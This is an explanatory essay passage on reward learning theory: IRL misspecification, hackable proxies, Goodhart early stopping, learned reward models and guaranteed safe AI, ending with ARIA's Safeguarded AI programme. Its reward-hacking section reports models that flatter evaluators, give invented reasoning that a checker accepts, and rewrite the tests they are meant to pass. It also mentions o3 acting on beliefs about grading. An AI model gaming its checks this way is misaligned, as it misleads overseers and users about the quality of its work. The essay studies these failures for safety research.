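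Skalse and colleagues tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 situations and four actions. A STARC measure had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, a clear but not enormous improvement on EPIC's 0.778. Estimates were less reliable in a simulated robot arm, where situations vary continuously. Without the scaling factor that caps distances at 1, the team estimated a distance of about 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions and 1.71 between opposite ones. These estimates ranked the pairs correctly but were inaccurate, since equivalent reward functions should have a distance of 0.

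### How small errors become large ones

This measure makes the question in the thesis precise. A model is ε-robust if the distance between the learned and true reward functions never exceeds ε. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that if either the assumed discount rate or the assumed dynamics are wrong by any amount, ε-robustness cannot be guaranteed for any ε below 0.5. Their earlier guess about nearly correct values was therefore wrong, at least as a guarantee.

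The side room example shows why. Suppose the changes were a hundred times larger, with 900 points for entering and −1,000 for leaving. At a discount rate of 0.9 they still cancel, so a method that assumes this rate cannot detect them. At 0.89, the detour gains 900 − 890 = 10 points. If that isn't enough to outweigh the rest of the reward function, larger changes in the same proportion would be.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the role of the dynamics with a grid that has a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 point for each of these moves. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the agent on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves straight, going right would earn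 1 point under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

A tiny error in the observed policy could also reverse the inferred goal. Boltzmann and entropy-maximising agents with very weak preferences act almost at random, so an agent that slightly likes something behaves almost like one that slightly dislikes it. Ruling out reward functions with small values doesn't fix this, since potential shaping can make the values large without strengthening the preference.

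### People whose preferences change over time

The usual models also assume exponential discounting, where each extra step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Many behavioural studies suggest that *hyperbolic* discounting fits people better. A reward after *t* steps then has weight 1/(1 + *kt*), so each extra step reduces its value by a smaller proportion than the step before.

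Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the results 30. With *k* = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

But once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals.

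A *resolute* agent buys a gym membership, sticks to its plan and exercises. A *naïve* agent buys one expecting to exercise, but then goes home instead. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this and never buys one. Skalse and Abate built a Boltzmann-style model of each agent and showed that the naïve and sophisticated models have their own forms of potential shaping. They left open which model best fits real people.

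They also found a problem that remains even if the method has the right model and unlimited data. We might want to help the naïve gym member by working out what they would choose if their preferences were consistent. In nearly all environments with a limited number of steps, their behaviour doesn't contain enough information to do this, unless the two ways of discounting treat the first step of delay identically. The person's actions fit several reward functions, and a consistent agent would act differently depending on which one it had. I find this result more worrying than the ones about small errors, because a better behavioural model would not help.

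### Worst cases and practical use

The sensitivity theorems concern the worst case, so a single pair of reward functions can rule out a guarantee, however unlikely that pair is. In the side-room example, the agent must care enormously about two events that almost cancel out. The earlier prize involves a more ordinary preference, and assuming 0.89 instead of 0.9 only changes its estimated value from 1.69 to 1.79.

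Prior knowledge could therefore help a lot. Skalse and Abate argue that if the true reward function is probably simple, the method favours simple ones, and the model is robust among simple reward functions, then the answer is probably close to the truth. The difficulty is finding a set of reward functions that leaves out all the troublesome pairs but still contains the true one. Skalse and Abate give an example where a wrong discount rate does no harm because it doesn't affect which policies are optimal. But in that example only one step ever earns a reward, which is rarely true of real preferences.

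Chan and colleagues (2021), whose experiments the long article discusses, confirmed that a wrong behavioural model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but found that making the model more accurate reduced those errors. Improving the model therefore seems worthwhile, even if it never guarantees that the inferred reward is correct. Learning the model from the same behaviour used to infer the reward is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that searching for the simplest combination of model and reward function always leaves degenerate solutions available.

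Other kinds of data may help more. Skalse and colleagues showed that combining two sources reduces ambiguity if each rules out something the other does not. Most sources leave similar gaps within a single environment, so the researchers suggest observing people in several. They also studied comparisons between short fragments of behaviour. If people sometimes choose the worse fragment, and do so more often when the two are close in value, then unlimited comparisons reveal the reward of every possible step. This works because the frequency of mistakes shows how strong a preference is. Judging a single step involves no discounting, so these comparisons also avoid the side-room problem. But the result depends on people making mistakes in exactly the assumed way, which is another behavioural model that could be wrong.

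IRL can be useful without a guarantee. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. This is strong evidence that IRL can work at scale, but on a task where the system can succeed by suggesting routes like the ones people choose, even if it infers the wrong reasons for their choices.

Economists often need more than this. Rawat and Rust also describe a study that inferred Danish car buyers' preferences under very high taxes on new cars, then used those preferences to predict the effects of taxes that Denmark had never tried. An AI system that acts for someone in unfamiliar situations would face a similar problem. The theorems are a good reason not to rely on behaviour alone in such situations, although they don't establish how large the errors will usually be.

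### Goals that a reward function can't express

All of this assumes that a reward function can represent the person's goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, showed that ordinary reward functions, which score each step without regard to what came before, often can't. They studied tasks with several objectives, tasks where risk matters as well as the average result, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. One modal task is to explore a building while always being able to get back to the entrance. In each class, ordinary reward functions can't express most tasks, so an IRL method would have no correct answer to find for those goals.

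## Optimising an imperfect reward, and the case for safety guarantees

Even when a reward function can express a person's goal, the one that designers write down or learn from data will probably differ a little from the true reward. Training then optimises this *proxy reward* instead. Skalse and his co-authors have studied when this is safe and what can happen when it isn't.

### Hackable rewards

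In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If *J*₁ is a policy's value under the true reward and *J*₂ its value under the proxy, this means that there are two policies π and π′ with

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

If there is no such pair, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

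Suppose an agent can choose between policies A, B and C, which have true rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and proxy rewards of 1, 3 and 2. Moving from A to either of the others improves both rewards. But moving from C to B raises the proxy from 2 to 3 and lowers the true reward from 3 to 2, so the two reward functions are hackable. If the agent could only choose between A and C, the same proxy would be safe.

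Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is safe if each plan either always cleans a given room or never does. Any plan the proxy prefers scores at least 1 point more on the other two rooms, and the kitchen is worth only 1 point, so the preferred plan can't be worse overall. A proxy that counts only the attic is unsafe, because it prefers cleaning the attic, worth 1 point, to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, worth 2.

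Even the first proxy becomes unsafe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy is to toss a coin and clean the attic only on heads, and another is to clean only the kitchen. The proxy gives the coin-toss policy half a point on average and the kitchen policy nothing, while the true reward gives them half a point and a full point.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If an agent can use any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value. In the geometric picture behind STARC, this is because when two reward functions point in different directions across the shape of possible policies, a small step from any policy inside the shape can increase one reward and decrease the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because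 they still fill a small region where such steps are possible.

A finite list of policies can help, because it may not include a policy where that small step would lead. For instance, a proxy that gives A, B and C values of 1, 2 and 2 is safe, since it gives B and C the same value but doesn't reverse their order. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses a list of only two policies, the one that training produces and a reference policy for comparison.

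Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would undervalue a policy that solved climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Almost every proxy is hackable in this sense, so developers can't use the theorem to identify which ones will cause trouble. The paper recommends using learned rewards to find a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

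### Goodhart's law and when to stop

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which Skalse co-wrote, examines a version of this in which the true reward first rises and then falls as an agent pursues a proxy reward harder.

For example, suppose the heating controller has up to 10 units of heat a day and sends *x* units to the bedrooms and *y* to the hall. The family cares more about the bedrooms, so the true reward is 2*x* + *y*, but the proxy is *x* + 2*y*. The controller starts by sending 2 units to each and always makes the change that raises the proxy fastest.

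| Stage | Bedrooms | Hall | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| All 10 units in use | 4 | 6 | 16 | 14 |
| Highest proxy reward | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

At first the controller can raise both rewards by adding heat everywhere. Once it reaches the limit, it can raise the proxy only by moving heat from the bedrooms to the hall, which lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues explain the general case in the same way. The possible policies form a shape, and optimisation moves through it until it reaches a boundary and has to turn. The new direction may lower the true reward even though the original one raised it. This is less likely when the proxy is close to the true reward. With a proxy of 3*x* + 2*y*, for example, the controller would move heat towards the bedrooms after reaching the limit.

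The paper turns this into a rule for stopping early. Let θ be an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true reward directions. Training should stop before the first step where

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction)

A low gain means the step points well away from the proxy's direction, so some true reward within the angle θ could go down. In the heating example, the angle is about 37 degrees and the right-hand side is about 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance before the controller reaches the limit and 0.71 afterwards. The rule therefore stops the controller at the limit, with a true reward of 14. Sending all the heat to the bedrooms would give 20, but the controller can't find this policy safely because the direction of the proxy's error is unknown.

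Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea in grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 situations. They made proxies by mixing a random true reward with another random reward in different proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 data points. The stopping rule prevented every such drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

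The paper calls the effect pervasive, which seems a bit strong for one case in five. The rate depends on how the team generated the rewards, so it may be very different for proxies that people design. In an earlier study, five of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues wrote by hand led to reward hacking. The stopping rule needs a reliable upper limit on the angle, and its guarantee fails if the true angle is larger. The rule makes most sense where a drop would be much worse than a mediocre result.

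### Accurate reward models can still mislead

Developers often judge a learned reward function, or *reward model*, by its average error on data similar to its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) shows why a low average error may not be enough. Optimisation changes the policy, so the system starts to do things that were rare in the training data, and the reward model may be badly wrong about them.

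Suppose a language model's ordinary answers all deserve 5 points out of 10, and the reward model scores them correctly. One answer in a thousand is harmful and deserves 0, but the reward model gives it 10. The average error is only 0.01 points. Yet a policy that maximises the learned reward will give the harmful answer every time.

Skalse and his co-authors proved that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret if the data cover everything the system could do. The error must be lower when the worst behaviour is rarer in the data. For any fixed error above zero, some realistic datasets still allow a policy with high regret.

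Developers usually add *regularisation*, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With the most common penalty, the best policy gives an answer *y* with probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/λ)

where π₀(*y*) is its original probability, *r*(*y*) is its learned reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. In this example, the harmful answer appears about 96% of the time if λ is 0.5, 13% if it is 1 and 1.2% if it is 2. A strong penalty therefore helps, but it would hold back a rare, excellent answer with the same score just as much. The paper proves that regularised training can still produce bad policies from accurate reward models, so developers can't rely on the penalty alone.

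### Reward hacking in language models

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the forms reward hacking takes in current systems. Models that learn from human preferences may become wordy or flattering, because people tended to approve of such answers during training. Other models learn from problems where a program checks only the final answer. A lucky guess with invented reasoning then gets the same score as a sound derivation, so this method is less safe than it looks. AI agents that write code sometimes rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass.

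*AI Finds A Way* distinguishes flawed rewards, which designers have to revise, from loopholes in the environment, which they have to close. Protecting the test files might stop an agent from rewriting them, but it won't make the tests a better measure of what users want.

Wang and colleagues also worry that a model may learn a general habit of satisfying the evaluator and apply it to new tasks. The growing grader gap in o3 is consistent with this concern, although the o3 study did not test whether particular hacks caused the gap.

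### Skalse's forecasts

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (February 2025), Skalse called the theory of reward learning a promising and very tractable way to work on outer alignment. He thought that with a bit more attention, researchers could realistically produce a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" in perhaps one to three years. The theory would establish which methods eventually learn a good enough reward function, how much data they need and what happens when their assumptions are slightly wrong.

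The three years end in February 2028, so it is too early to call this forecast wrong. Skalse also made the forecast without counting on strong AI proof assistants, and AI systems have since become far better at mathematics. But many of the main results so far are negative, like those on discount rates and hackable proxies, and developers might mostly learn from a complete theory which guarantees they can't have.

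His expectation that reward optimisation would become important again has held up better. Skalse argued that imitation ties a system to what people already know how to do. A chess program that learns only from human games may become slightly better than the best players by combining their strengths, but it needs something like reward maximisation to invent entirely new strategies. Developers now use RL heavily to train language models in mathematics and coding. This was already under way when Skalse wrote. OpenAI had released o1, a reasoning model trained with large-scale RL, the previous September, so his remark that the reward step was not essential for language models was already becoming out of date.

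Skalse also thought that purely empirical methods could not give acceptable assurance that very powerful AI is safe. The o3 results support part of this view, since a model that acts on its beliefs about grading may behave differently outside a test. But they don't show that mathematics can do better. Skalse acknowledged that his agenda does not help with inner alignment, which may be the bigger problem.

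### Guaranteed safe AI

One possible answer is to check what an AI system does from the outside, without relying on its goals. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of methods for this with three components:

- A *world model* describes what the system's actions would do. For the heating controller, it might describe how heat moves through the house at any outdoor temperature between −10 and 15 degrees.
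- A *safety specification* defines which results are acceptable, such as a chance below 1 in 1,000 that the baby's bedroom falls under 16 degrees this week.
- A *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and provides a proof or other evidence that people can inspect.

The guarantee could be a proof that no unacceptable outcome will occur, a limit on the probability of one, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing power. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide such a guarantee. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

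Dalrymple and colleagues cite Skalse's work on reward hacking to point out that a specification can still be a bad proxy. However, they require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep seeking a higher score. In the heating example, the controller would gain nothing by making an already safe bedroom warmer.

Simple world models can be written by hand, but complicated ones may need help from AI. One option is for language models to write them as programs that people can read. Skalse had suggested something similar in July 2023, in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*. Skalse observed that we can trust a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician, because we can check it ourselves, whereas a weak chess player can't check a grandmaster's move. If language models wrote AI systems as readable code, people could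 check the code without understanding the language models. Skalse accepted that, in practice, the language model would still have to be aligned well enough to do the work.

### Can the world be modelled well enough?

Critics mostly doubt the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to simplified models and not to the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers formally verified that its onboard software would run as designed, but this did not guarantee a safe landing.

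A commenter on Dickson's post pointed out that the problem arises even within software. A programmer might prove that a program does what it should, but it would be much harder to prove that its ordinary messages will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. The problem is harder still in biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that checking the effects of synthetic DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

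Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, wrote in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model needs to be sound but not exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will be below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers could also monitor the system as it runs and switch to a simpler backup if events differ from the model's predictions.

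This is a good answer for a heating system or a power grid, where engineers know which quantities matter and can set safe limits for them. It is less convincing for DNA or human society, where nobody has a full list of what could go wrong. A model can always allow for more possibilities, but if it allows for too many, the verifier will reject almost everything the AI system proposes.

Time adds to the difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is safe according to the model stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least

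(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>

If ε is 0.1% an hour, this probability is about 85% after a week but only about 0.02% after a year. Ammann suggests giving guarantees for short periods and renewing them, which works only if the system can stop safely when a renewal fails.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. I don't think this argument is conclusive, because a safety guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try, while an attacker needs only one that works. The system may also make its predictions in a form that people can't check.

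### ARIA changes direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has tried to put these ideas into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA (2026) reported in April that Ammann had taken over as the programme's leader from David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers", systems that verify its actions before they are carried out.

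The programme began to change course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected. He now thought many of the capabilities the programme needed would arrive without its help, so the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI.

Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and verification. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

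Verified software has a better record than verified models of society. An earlier US programme built software with formally verified components that withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple expects AI to make such work faster and cheaper. He also thinks proof checkers give feedback that is much harder to hack than ordinary tests, because a proof must cover every case. But software can be proved to meet a specification that is itself wrong, so Ammann wants better ways for people to examine specifications and assumptions.

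The new plan still involves checking the work of AI systems that people don't fully trust, but it starts where critics had fewer objections. Hatfield-Dodds supported using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other AI safety work. The plan still requires alignment, because Ammann writes that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is. She leaves open whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
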